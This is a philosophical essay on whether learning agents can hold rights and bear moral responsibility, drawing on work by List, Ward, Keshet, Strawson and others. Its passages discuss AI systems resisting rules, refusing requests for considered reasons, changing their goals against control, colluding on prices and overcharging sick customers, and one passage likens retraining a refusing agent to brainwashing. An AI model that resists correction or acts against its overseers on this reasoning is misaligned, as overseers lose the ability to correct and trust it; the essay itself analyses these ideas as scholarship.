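*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats moral talk as a form of social sanctioning and doesn't look for a further fact that makes norms binding. On this view, people who call a norm moral are claiming that it is exceptionally important and applies widely or even universally. If agent A tells agent B that it is wrong to crash another agent's job, A is pressuring B and ranking this norm above, say, the rule for naming files.

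Leibo and colleagues are pragmatists, who ask whether a distinction makes a practical difference. They would see little point in asking whether B "really" has a duty if a community can identify B, complain to it and penalise it. Others would need to be able to address B and affect its conduct through sanctions.

Reinforcement learners can already sanction each other by zapping, but a zap doesn't express how important a norm is or how widely it applies. Language-model agents can easily say both, but it is much less clear that their words work as sanctions among them. On Moltbook, for example, nobody has shown that a complaint changed what an agent did.

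Bad norms are a problem for this view too. The unmarked agents could call it wrong for a marked agent to resist. A marked agent could call the rule unjust, which would also be a sanction, though probably a weak one. Leibo and colleagues could ask which norm is more useful, but the rule is useful to 80 of the agents. Anyone who thinks the marked agent would be right even if nobody listened believes in something this view leaves out. A pragmatist would reply that the belief has no practical effect until it persuades somebody.

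Anyone who accepts the pragmatist view still has to say which community's recognition counts. Leibo and colleagues think that an entity gains the status of a person when the community it seeks to join recognises it as one. Customers give no such recognition to two pricing algorithms that enforce high prices on each other. By the same reasoning, a norm among agents would give them rights against people only if people came to recognise the norm.

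### Who can hold a right

Even if B has a duty to keep off the processor, A has a corresponding right only if A can hold rights. The two main theories of rights differ on what makes something able to hold them.

Under the will theory, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. The holder can waive the duty or insist on it, so Hart called such a person "a small scale sovereign". This is the control theory of directed duties seen from the right-holder's side. Under the interest theory, a right serves its holder's interests. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, requires that the holder be capable of having rights and that some aspect of its well-being be reason enough, other things being equal, to hold others under a duty.

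Each theory has trouble with familiar cases. The will theory leaves no room for a right that its holder can't waive, although many people think the right not to be enslaved can't be waived. The interest theory has to explain why some people benefit from a duty without having a right. You may gain a great deal if the lottery pays your spouse for a winning ticket, but you have no right that it do so. Similarly, if the company orders B to clear the disk for the company's own convenience, A's jobs will run better, but A doesn't acquire a right to a clear disk.

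The theories also give different results for different candidates:

| Candidate | Does it have a good that a duty could serve? | Can it waive or enforce the duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Infant | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes, if its good is more than that of its owners, staff and customers | Yes, through its officers |
| Reinforcement learner | Nothing in its behaviour settles this | Not in the experiments on property and sanctions |
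| Language-model agent with memory | Disputed | Partly, within limits that its operator sets |

The standard objection to the will theory is that infants cannot waive or enforce anyone's duties, so the theory implies that they have no rights. A parent can do both on an infant's behalf, but it seems wrong to conclude that the parent therefore holds the right, because a torturer would wrong the infant.

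A company is a much easier case for the will theory, because its officers can forgive a debt or sue to collect it. Defenders of the interest theory must decide whether a company's losses are bad for the company itself or only for the people connected with it.

A reinforcement learner has a stake in points if it acts as if it cares about them, and researchers can establish this from its behaviour. They can't establish in the same way that it has an interest in points, which would require that losing them is bad for it. The "well-being" of Woodgate's agents is a formula, and they would behave identically if the programmers had named it "score". Some learners may still have interests, but the fact that sanctions change their behaviour is not evidence of this.

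The will theory is hardly more favourable to the claim that these agents have rights. Designers could model a waiver by giving a learner an action that switched off the penalty for taking its apples, so that it could let a neighbour pick some. The learner would then control a penalty, but the argument from emergence would still have to show that the neighbour had a duty the learner could waive.

A language-model agent has a stronger case for having rights under the will theory. A can delete its file to let B in, store a note that it gave up one hour, and object if B takes two. Without memory, it couldn't hold B to those terms a day later. Even so, the right may not be A's own. A bank clerk who can waive a late fee controls the customer's duty to pay, but the money is owed to the bank. Similarly, if the company can let B in over A's objection, and A then has no complaint against either of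 them, A has been administering the company's right.

The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan combines the two theories by saying that a claim gives its holder however much control over another's duty advances the holder's interests. The infant clearly has interests but no control, and it could presumably still hold a claim, since control would do it no good. The language-model agent has some control but no clear interests, and it would need interests to hold a claim, however skilfully it managed its waivers and complaints.

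### Rights without duties, and duties without rights

The step from duties to rights in the argument from emergence needs more support. An infant has rights but no duties. B could be in the opposite position, with a duty to respect people's work but no claim against anyone. Leibo and colleagues describe legal arrangements of both kinds. Maritime courts can seize and sell a ship to pay for harm it has done, while New Zealand's Whanganui River has legal personhood, with people treated as its guardians.

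Rights and duties may also have different origins in morality. Valentini (2017), in *There are no natural rights*, argues that some duties exist without any social norm, but that every moral right depends on a legal or conventional norm, which gives the right-holder standing to demand that others do what they must. If so, a duty not to destroy people's work could exist before agents develop a norm about files. A shared norm could then give someone standing to complain when a job crashes.

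That someone could be the person who gave A its job. She has an interest in the result, can agree to let B go first, and can demand an explanation if B doesn't wait. So on either theory, the file rule could protect a right of hers even if A can't hold one.

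## Whether a learning agent can be responsible as a person is

Suppose B starts a job while A's file is in the folder, and this crashes A's job. The woman who was waiting for A's result has grounds for complaint, but it isn't obvious that she can complain to B. If a colleague had crashed her job, she could ask him why, resent it if he didn't care, and expect him to make up for it. Some of these responses may make sense towards a learning agent even if others don't.

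### From causing a harm to deserving blame

A person can cause a harm without being to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion she had no reason to expect. Similarly, B crashed A's job even if a network fault had hidden A's file from B.

Two other relations lie between causing a harm and deserving blame. An act is attributable to an agent if it reflects the agent's own values or character. The crash is attributable to B if B ranks its own jobs above everyone else's, but not if the network fault caused it. An agent is answerable for an act if others can properly ask the agent for its reasons and judge them.

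Someone who blames an agent attributes bad conduct to it, demands better, and is ready to treat it worse for falling short. The philosopher Gary Watson argues that the last two raise questions of fairness that attribution doesn't. A man's cruelty may be attributable to him, yet it may be unfair to hold it fully against him if his upbringing made it extremely hard to learn respect for others.

A learning agent might be responsible in some of these ways and not in others. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, attributes this view to the philosopher Daniel Tigard. On this view, an artificial agent with no regard for others could still be responsible in the sense that its acts reveal its character or judgments.

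### Accountability to a forum

Writers on government use "accountability" for a relation between an agent and a forum. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, defines it as the forum's ability to ask the agent for information about its actions, discuss that information with it, and sanction it. His example is Magna Carta, which in 1215 set up a forum of 25 barons to watch over the king of England. Any four of them could bring a complaint to him and demand redress, and if he refused, the barons could use force.

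A company often answers for an AI system. In 2020, outside auditors examined the hiring software of the firm pymetrics. They checked, among other things, whether the firm properly tested its models against a rule that no group's hiring rate should fall below 80 percent of the highest group's. The firm, rather than the software, explained the code to the auditors, who published their verdict. In Houston, by contrast, a school district used a proprietary algorithm to evaluate teachers, with dismissals among the consequences, and neither the teachers nor the district could find out how it reached its results. The teachers won in court about a decade after the district introduced the algorithm.

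Kun regards sanctions as a way to improve future conduct, so his model of the process ends with an update to the AI. The company could set up such a forum for its own agents. B would produce its logs, reply to objections and perhaps lose an hour of processor time. B would then be accountable to the forum in Kun's sense, provided that losing the hour affected something B has a stake in. But a family could take a four-year-old through the same steps, and most people would still doubt that the child deserved blame. The forum's powers therefore determine who has to answer to it without settling who is fit to be blamed.

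### Conditions on the agent

List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, proposes three conditions for being fit to be held responsible:

- **Moral agency.** The agent can judge its choices right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgments.
- **Knowledge.** It has the information it needs to make those judgments, or reasonable access to it.
- **Control.** It has the control required to choose between its options.

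An agent needs all three. Many animals pursue goals based on what they perceive, but List says they are not moral agents, because they make no judgments of right and wrong. He also rejects the idea that we should hold something responsible merely because nobody else is. If a hurricane does great damage and people bear little responsibility for it, the hurricane doesn't become responsible for the rest.

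The philosopher Philip Pettit calls an agent that meets the first condition "conversable". Others can challenge its actions with moral reasons, and it can offer a justification in return. List sees no reason in principle why software couldn't do this, though he thought the systems that existed when he wrote fell short. Designers could program moral constraints into a system or train it on examples of good decisions. Morality is very hard to write down as a set of rules, and training may capture human judgment better, but programmed constraints are easier to verify in advance.

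P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) starts from emotions such as resentment and gratitude. These reactive attitudes respond to the good or ill will that people show each other. If someone treads on your hand by accident, you resent it less than if he did it out of contempt. The accident excuses him on that occasion, but you can still demand regard from him. Young children, by contrast, are exempt, because nobody can reasonably demand it of them. Strawson called the stance we take towards exempt agents the objective attitude.

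John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza looked instead at the process that produces an action. They drew on an example by Harry Frankfurt in which Black is ready to force Jones to do something if Jones shows any sign of not doing it. Jones does it of his own accord, so Black never steps in. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that an agent is responsible if the process behind the action was its own and was moderately responsive to reasons. An agent acting from such a process may miss some good reasons, but it responds to reasons in an understandable pattern. If it treats one reason as sufficient, it also treats a stronger one as sufficient, and some of the reasons it responds to are moral. On this account, having a predetermined output doesn't by itself disqualify a program from being responsible.

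### Three agents that keep a price high

Suppose that three firms keep their prices well above the competitive level. One leaves the price to a Q-learner like those in Calvano's experiment, another to a language-model agent with lasting memory, and the last to a human manager. Each of the three causes customers to overpay. The accounts apply as follows:

| | Q-learner | Language-model agent | Manager |
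|---|---|---|---|
| A forum can question, discuss and sanction | It can inspect the table of estimates, but not discuss it | It can question and discuss; the effect of sanctions is uncertain | Yes |
| Moral agency | No | It can judge; whether it acts on its judgments is uncertain | Yes |
| Knowledge | No, it sees only past prices and its own profit | Yes, if it has information about customers | Yes |
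| Control | It selects among 15 prices | Within its operator's instructions | Yes, unless someone coerces her |
| Fit target of resentment | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Responsive to reasons | Only to profit | To some moral reasons, perhaps erratically | Yes |

The Q-learner fails nearly every test of responsibility. Customers may resent the firm that uses it, but not its table of estimates. Telling the Q-learner that pensioners can't afford their medicine has no effect, because it has no input for that information.

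It is harder to say whether a language-model agent can be responsible. It can discuss whether the price is fair and would probably recognise an excuse, but it is unclear whether its judgments guide what it does. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compared models with people on how responsible patients are for smoking, drinking, taking drugs or eating badly. The models agreed with people about responsibility for the behaviour. Those trained to reason also closely matched people's views on responsibility for the resulting disease, while the others attributed less responsibility for it than people did. Yet the models refused to act on these assessments in healthcare decisions.

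This gap doesn't show that the models fail List's first condition. A doctor may think that a smoker caused her own illness and still believe that she should get the same treatment as anyone else. Ignoring fault is then the appropriate response to the doctor's moral judgments taken together. To count the gap against the models, one would have to show that they declined to act even where they judged that they should.

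Fischer and Ravizza's account suggests a more direct test. Researchers could tell the pricing agent that customers are overpaying by 10 percent, then by 30 percent, then that some are going without medicine. If it lowers the price for the first reason but not for the last, its pattern of responses makes no sense. They could also change the prompt's layout while keeping the reasons the same. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) cites evidence that language models can respond to such irrelevant features, which would count against moderate responsiveness. People are inconsistent too, so researchers should compare the agent's errors with those of a manager we would hold responsible.

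### Blame or only training

Strawson wrote that we regard an agent exempt from blame as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". This contrast between blame and training is awkward for learning agents, because their behaviour comes from training.

Some philosophers have denied that there is much contrast. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking on whom punishment or reward would have its intended effect. By this standard, the Q-learner is responsible for the high price if deducting a fine from its recorded profit would bring the price down. But the programmer may be a better target, since she can change how the program's profit is calculated. R. Jay Wallace objects that this approach leaves out the attitude behind blame, which is directed at an individual for having done wrong. If only good effects mattered, they could sometimes justify treating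 an innocent person as guilty.

Gogoshin defends a related view based on how people actually treat each other. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to finish watching a match, and the friend resents it. On Gogoshin's view, the resentment is unpleasant for the man and so gives him a reason to keep his next promise. This reason is separate from the moral one, since breaking the promise was wrong whether or not the friend minded. People cannot see each other's motives, so blame mostly shapes behaviour, and an adult can satisfy our practices of holding each other responsible by reliably following the rules. Gogoshin concludes that a robot that reliably follows them is also morally responsible in this limited sense. Full moral autonomy takes more, but our practices neither require it nor do much to develop it.

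This describes part of blame well, but people also listen to excuses. If the man had missed the move because his car broke down, the friend would still have carried the boxes alone but would have had no reason to resent him. Blame therefore depends on what people can find out about motives, even though they sometimes misjudge them.

A Q-learner learns from a penalty in the same way whether or not it has an excuse. If a network fault hides A's file, B may see an empty folder and start a job that crashes. A Q-learner in B's place will lower its estimate of the value of starting a job when the folder looks empty, although it did nothing wrong. A fine of 2 points and a slump in demand that loses it 2 points produce the same correction. The designers could cancel the penalty whenever there was a good excuse, but then they, rather than the agent, would be judging the excuse.

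A language-model agent can at least receive the reason along with the penalty. A might write to B, "You crashed my job although my file was there", and B could reply that the file hadn't appeared. The company could instead retrain B overnight, without explanation, until it stopped crashing jobs. Both methods might change B's conduct equally, but only A's message gives B a judgment it can accept or dispute.

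An experiment could show whether B responds to the reason for a rebuke or only to the rebuke itself. Suppose A rebukes B for using the processor during an hour that A had given up. If B stops using such hours, the rebuke has worked as conditioning. If B points to A's waiver and carries on, but still changes its conduct after justified rebukes, it is responding to more than disapproval.

Blame can aim to improve conduct and still differ from mere training in how it does so. McGeer (2014) reads even Strawson as a consequentialist, and Manuel Vargas justifies responsibility practices by their tendency to cultivate moral agency. On Vargas's view, a good practice of blame makes people better at recognising moral reasons. A penalty that only makes a price less profitable fails by that standard, even if the price falls.

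### Values that someone else installed

Even if B did respond to moral reasons, its designers would have given it the values by which it weighs them. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, argue that this would prevent it from being responsible. They grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on its values, but their objection concerns how the robot got these things.

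The philosopher Alfred Mele tells a story about Ann, a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he has Beth brainwashed into Ann's values without her knowledge. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and endorses her new life when she reflects on it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although nothing in their present psychology distinguishes them.

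Unlike Beth, a new robot has no earlier values to erase. Mele therefore adds the case of a devil who creates an agent with certain values already in place. If the agent cannot shed them, or bring about conditions in which it could, he counts them as compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots in four steps:

1. A robot needs some built-in objective, such as a reward function, or it won't do anything, including learn.
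2. The objective guides everything that the robot learns later, and the robot can't shed it.
3. The objective is therefore compelled, and the robot doesn't hold it autonomously.
4. The robot's responsibility for actions rooted in that objective is undermined.

Genes and upbringing install people's values too, but Hakli and Mäkelä answer that responsibility depends on how a person's values are determined, not on whether something determines them. They imagine a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he grows uneasy, reflects on his life, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that we can even imagine this story about a robot. They extended the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), where they also deny that robots could be partially responsible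 as members of a team with people.

The argument fits the Q-learner well. Its reward is profit, it never stops pursuing profit, and nothing it learns could lead it to question that aim. The argument fits a language model less well. Ward points out that an agent trained on a reward doesn't necessarily adopt that reward as its goal. Once training ends, the model receives no more rewards but keeps the dispositions in its weights. Experiments would have to test whether B could shed one of these dispositions, for example by storing a reflection that lastingly changed how it acted.

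Responsibility also probably does not require values that one can shed. Many parents never chose to care about their children and could not stop if they tried, yet we give them credit for what they do out of that care. Some philosophers go further and treat history as irrelevant. They hold that an agent can be blamed for a cruel act if it expresses what the agent now judges worth doing, however the agent came to judge that way. Susan Wolf's character JoJo is a hard case for them. A dictator raises him to be a sadistic tyrant, and he is entirely content with his values. Wolf thinks it may be unfair to blame him because his upbringing left him unable to see that cruelty is wrong. If she is right, a learning agent's history matters to its responsibility mainly because it affects whether the agent can tell right from wrong.

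Mele's story is a better objection to retraining than to the original training. When developers first train a model, it has no settled outlook to overwrite. Retraining B later because it kept refusing, for considered reasons, to do what they wanted is much closer to what the dean did to Beth.

### Ward's conditions for personhood

The soldier's son examined his own values and changed. Ward makes the ability to do this part of his third necessary condition for AI personhood. The other two are agency and theory of mind, the capacity to have beliefs about what others believe and want. He thinks a person must also use theory of mind to communicate. On one influential account of meaning, if A means something by a message to B, A intends B to recognise that A intends B to respond. The table summarises the evidence Ward cites.

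| Condition | Evidence as of January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Agency: adapting robustly, in many environments, in pursuit of coherent goals | GPT-4 reached human level on many tasks, but irrelevant features of a prompt could change how models behaved |
| Theory of mind and language | Models beat people on some tests of false beliefs, irony and indirect requests, but results depended heavily on prompts and training |
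| Self-awareness: knowing facts about oneself and one's situation | Models answered questions about themselves better than chance but worse than people |
| Self-awareness: introspection | Models predicted their own behaviour in imagined situations; models fine-tuned to make risky choices could describe that tendency, though the training data never mentioned it |
| Self-awareness: reflecting on one's values and changing as a result | Ward knew of no tests |

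Ward called this evidence inconclusive. The models have improved greatly since then, so the weak scores in the table don't show what current ones can do. A July 2026 review of the evidence on introspection, Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, includes an experiment that planted the activation pattern for a known concept in a model and measured how this affected the model's reports about its own state. The models had limited introspective awareness, but it was highly unreliable and depended on context. An agent that often misreports its own states is a poor witness before a forum, though people also invent reasons for what they did.

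The test that matters most for responsibility is missing. A researcher could give an agent with memory a policy that it endorses, let it discover over many tasks that the policy harms someone, and see whether it revises the policy unprompted. The revision would have to persist in new settings and withstand bad arguments against it, because otherwise it might only be a response to the latest text.

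Developers may have reason not to want an agent to pass. Ward warns that an agent able to reflect on its goals may change them, which would make it harder to align and control. This ability would make B more like the soldier's son, but it could also lead B to abandon the values its designers gave it, including the good ones.

### After copying or retraining

A person who wrongs someone on Monday is still around on Friday to answer for it, but the company can copy B, erase its memory or change its weights in the meantime. Ward asks whether each copy of a model's weights would be a separate person, whether all the copies would be the same person, and what would follow if one copy were fine-tuned slightly. He doubts that these questions have determinate answers.

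In such cases, different kinds of responsibility can fall on different agents. Suppose the company runs 100 copies of B with the same weights and instructions, and one of them ignores a file and crashes A's job. Only that copy caused the crash. But if it did so because of a disposition stored in the weights, all 100 copies share that disposition and any correction should reach all of them, even though the other 99 have done nothing to apologise for.

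Suppose the company copies the offender after the crash. Both successors remember doing it, and both might apologise. If the penalty is two hours without the processor, it is unclear whether each should lose two hours or one. People are not copied, so ordinary ideas about what an offender deserves offer little guidance. If the company instead erases the offender's memory, B can no longer explain itself, although its disposition is unchanged. List recommends the "ethical black box", proposed by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, which continuously records a system's inputs and internal states, like an aircraft's flight recorder. A forum could then reconstruct the decision even if the agent had forgotten it.

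Retraining also complicates responsibility. In Kun's model of accountability, a sanction should lead to an update. If the company retrains B after the crash, B may never do it again, but the company can also report that the version responsible no longer exists. With a method like ENGRAM, which moves lessons from stored records into the weights, B could even keep the lesson but lose the record of the crash. A reformed person, by contrast, can usually remember what she did, explain why she now rejects it and make amends.

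List compares a system's designers to parents, who do much to shape a person but are not normally responsible for what she does as an adult. The comparison shows that causing an agent to exist doesn't make someone responsible for everything it does. But parents can't restore an adult daughter from an earlier copy or edit her character overnight. A company that keeps these powers over B bears more responsibility than a parent does, and it can still be held responsible after B has changed.

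### The argument from sampling

All of this would be beside the point if language models never choose anything. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that they don't. His argument applies to transformer-based systems, the kind behind most language models:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent whose actions express commitments.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
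3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

For the first premise, Keshet contrasts someone who deliberately deceives another with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver's act expresses a commitment, however bad, that she can be asked to defend.

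The second premise depends on a distinction between two ways a state can be about something. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard has a thought that means something to her, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is malfunctioning, not mistaken, because its reading gets its meaning from the people who use it. Keshet calls the person's kind of meaning intrinsic and the thermometer's derived. Keeping a promise requires intrinsic meaning, since the promiser has to understand what she has committed to.

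In the third premise, free will means acting for reasons, with control over actions that one regards as one's own. This doesn't require actions to be unpredictable, so Keshet doesn't disagree with philosophers who think free will is compatible with determinism.

Most of the argument rests on the fourth premise, which Keshet supports by describing how the models work. A model gives every possible next token, or piece of text, a score. The program converts the scores to probabilities by the same exponential rule that Oldenburg and Tan's model uses for the values of actions, except that it first divides each score by the temperature. It then usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities. If the only options are "wait", with a score of 2, and "start", with a score of 1, B writes "wait" 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 percent at 0.5. B may give a different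 answer when run again, but Keshet denies that this variation is a choice, because a random draw involves neither weighing alternatives nor committing to the result. He extends this to models that reason at length. They may generate several lines of argument and select one, but he argues that they select by likelihood, consistency or an external score, without recognising the arguments as reasons.

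Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but this supports a weaker conclusion than his title suggests. A program can remove the randomness by always taking the highest-scoring token, and he would not regard the resulting model as any more responsible. The source of the scores is what matters. Suppose that "wait" scores 5 points more than "start" when A's file is in the folder, and 5 points less when it isn't. At a temperature of 1, B waits more than 99 percent of the time when the file is there and less than 1 percent when it isn't. The random draw adds a little noise to a process that responds to the file, but that noise doesn't show whether B is responding to the file as a reason.

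The strongest reply combines Fischer and Ravizza's account with functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system's parts do, not on what they are made of. Neurons don't recognise reasons either, and a complete description of a brain in terms of cells and chemicals would mention no commitments, but people still have them. Likewise, a true description of a model as calculating probabilities doesn't rule out that it also responds to reasons. Keshet anticipates both parts of this reply. He answers that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a model's behaviour, and that matching a person's inputs and outputs wouldn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But the first answer assumes the point in dispute, that a process can't be both statistical and responsive to reasons.

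His description of training is also incomplete. He describes models as learning to predict human text, with sampling applied only afterwards. Ward notes that developers usually then fine-tune them by reinforcement learning, which trains a model using rewards for its own outputs. This doesn't prove that the model acts for reasons, but at that stage it learns more than regularities in text that people wrote.

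Keshet argues that a model does not regard its actions as its own, because he finds no self-reference in how it produces its outputs. The experiments in which models described their own learned tendencies are some evidence against this. His better point is that a model may insist in one conversation that people should keep promises and defend breaking them in another, without reconciling the two. An agent with lasting memory, however, can store a promise, find it a week later, and either keep it at some loss to itself or explain why it no longer should. If it did so reliably, and the stored promise outweighed new instructions to ignore it, it would be hard to say what kind of commitment it lacked, except one that meant something to the agent itself.

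This leaves only the argument's appeal to intrinsic meaning. Keshet allows that intrinsic meaning may have a physical basis, but he gives no test for telling, from the workings of a brain and a model alone, which of them has it. His argument gives good reason not to treat fluent moral talk or varied answers as proof of responsibility, but it doesn't establish that no such system could be responsible.

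### A capacity or a position

Fenoglio thinks responsibility depends on an agent's position in a practice where participants assess one another, rather than on its having the right capacity. On this view, to undertake a commitment is to hold a position in which others can challenge what you say, penalise you and stop treating you as entitled to say it, and you can do the same to them. When people use a language model, they do all the assessing and bear all the consequences. Making the model more capable doesn't change this arrangement, so no test of its abilities could show that it has become responsible.

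This explains why B's fluent apology may count for so little, since nothing happens to B if the apology turns out to be empty. But a position can't be the whole of responsibility either. A slave society may refuse to hear enslaved people in their own defence, although they are as able as anyone to answer for themselves. Critics of Strawson similarly complain that tying responsibility to a community's practices seems to put those practices beyond criticism. A community could also make the opposite mistake and put List's hurricane on trial. An agent's abilities give others a reason to grant it the position or to withhold it.

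Fenoglio leaves open whether artificial systems could hold such a position within future institutions. A and B already meet some of the requirements, since they can challenge each other's conduct and lose processor time for breaches. But the company decides what counts as a breach and whether any penalty stands, and neither agent can hold the company to any obligation.

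## Whether a learning agent can be responsible as an institution is

The company that runs A and B isn't a human being either. It has no feelings or brain, yet customers blame it for what it does and courts make it pay damages. If blaming the company is more than shorthand for blaming its staff, then something other than a human being can be responsible, and perhaps a learning agent can be too.

### Companies and states as agents

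The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that such talk was shorthand. On his view, someone who says that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law means only that most industrial workers are. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, allows that Quinton may be right about the working class, but not about organised groups such as firms and states. His argument has two premises:

1. Social scientists can't explain the behaviour of certain organised groups without treating them as agents.
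2. If scientists can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have reason to think that it has the property, unless other considerations outweigh this.

So we have reason to think these groups are agents. List defines an agent as anything that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both. This is a low standard, which even a thermostat arguably meets.

List supports the first premise by pointing to economists, who model a firm as pursuing profit based on its beliefs about the market, and to scholars of international relations, who modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. The second premise is the reasoning by which people accept that gravity is real, because physicists need gravity to explain what they observe.

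The first premise is easier to doubt. An economist may treat a firm as one agent only because nobody has data on everyone inside it, which would make the model convenient but not indispensable. List himself doesn't count strikers, villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, or pedestrians who happen to be on the same street as group agents, because the individuals' own choices explain what happens. A firm can differ from these groups because its decisions don't always match its members' opinions.

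### A verdict that no judge supports

Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if he did what the other side alleges, the contract forbade it, and the contract was valid. The judges answer as follows:

| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did he do it? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did the contract forbid it? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
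| Was the contract valid? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is he liable? | No | No | No | No |

The majority answers contradict each other, so the court can't adopt all four. If it votes on the three questions and derives its verdict from the results, it finds the defendant liable, although every judge thinks he isn't. If it votes only on liability, it clears him, but it must reject something that most of its judges believe. List reports that any democratic group that wants consistent judgments on connected questions must sometimes depart from its majority on one of them.

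The verdict still depends entirely on the judges' votes and the court's procedure. But someone who knew only what each judge thought about liability would predict the wrong verdict. To explain the verdict, they would have to look at the court's findings and how it reasons from them.

It is less clear that the judges escape responsibility. If a judge answers only for verdicts she supports, nobody is responsible. If she answers for the difference her votes make, all three are responsible, because each could have reversed the verdict by changing one "yes" to "no". But with nine judges, three voting in each of these ways, every question passes by six votes to three, and no judge could have changed the verdict alone. List mentions a subtler test, under which a judge contributed if her vote was a necessary part of some set of votes that was enough for the result. Five "yes" votes are enough to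 carry a question, and each is necessary to that set, so all nine judges contributed. Whether the verdict leaves a shortfall of individual responsibility therefore depends on the test.

### The ferry and the lift

In 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost two hundred people. An official inquiry found that the operating company, Townsend Thoresen, had very poor safety standards throughout. But the legal proceedings focused on individual fault, and nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List and Pettit use the case to argue that the company itself should have been held responsible for the disaster.

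In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines create a similar problem. People are usually responsible only for what they can control. A machine's operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user by specifying what the machine will do. If a candle used in the ordinary way burns down a house, the user is responsible, but if it explodes, the maker is.

A learning machine doesn't fit this scheme because it changes after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagined a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had altered its own settings. The failure was not necessarily a defect either, since reinforcement learners must make errors to learn by trial and error. Matthias concluded that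 society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, gives a definition. A responsibility gap exists if and only if:

- a "merely minimal agent", which can decide and act but can't be responsible, does something;
- no one is responsible for it; and
- a human who had done the same thing would be responsible.

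List changes the middle condition to say that no one else is *fully* responsible, so the gap remains even if an engineer is partly responsible. Under Himmelreich's wording, that engineer's partial responsibility would be enough to close it.

Himmelreich denies that lack of control creates such gaps. He imagines a commander who orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The commander didn't control that bombing, but on Himmelreich's account she controls an outcome if some order of hers would reliably bring it about and it would reliably not occur without the order. She therefore controls the risk of a wrongful attack, which exists if she launches the drone and not if she doesn't. Similarly, whoever installs the learning lift controls whether tenants face a risk of long waits.

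Matthias's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from unpredictability alone, and List agrees that unpredictability by itself doesn't excuse makers and operators. But being responsible for a reasonable risk seems less serious than being responsible for a deliberate killing, so the kind of partial responsibility gap List describes could remain.

### What may be left over for the system

List thinks that people share responsibility for an AI system's actions only if they operated it knowingly and willingly, authorised its use, or designed it. Their combined responsibility may still fall short of full responsibility. Suppose a firm's pricing agent learns, after months of use, to charge more to customers who mention an illness. The designers tested it carefully, the regulator approved it, and the operator had no sign of the change. A human manager who set prices this way would be fully responsible,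 but none of these people seems to be, so either the agent bears some of the responsibility or nobody does.

List doesn't infer from this that the agent bears the responsibility. The agent would also have to meet his three conditions for being fit to be held responsible. In *Group Responsibility*, he credits the philosopher Hein Duijf with pointing out other ways to respond to an apparent gap. One could deny that there is a gap, or hold individuals to a stricter standard. The operator in the pricing case might be responsible for not checking what the agent had learned.

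List also argues that agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware", so a company is in effect an artificial intelligence that runs on people. If so, corporate responsibility is already an example of AI responsibility.

### The case against the comparison

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reject the comparison between corporate and AI responsibility. They deny that a harm creates a fixed amount of responsibility that someone must bear. People may or may not have acted badly, and if nobody is responsible, no responsibility has been left unassigned.

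This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a responsibility gap that there must be a responsible agent. It also raises a problem for List's use of "fully". He measures the shortfall in responsibility against what a human would bear for the same act, but a manager who knowingly overcharges sick customers and an engineer who takes a reasonable risk have done different things, so there is no reason to expect the engineer's responsibility, even added to everyone else's, to equal the manager's.

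The philosopher Peter Königs takes a middle position: autonomous robots do create responsibility gaps, but the gaps need not be a problem. *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* compares a gap that isn't a problem to a calamity that doesn't bother anyone, and argues that calling something a responsibility gap already implies that it matters. Bhargava and Velasquez avoid this objection because they don't think there is a gap.

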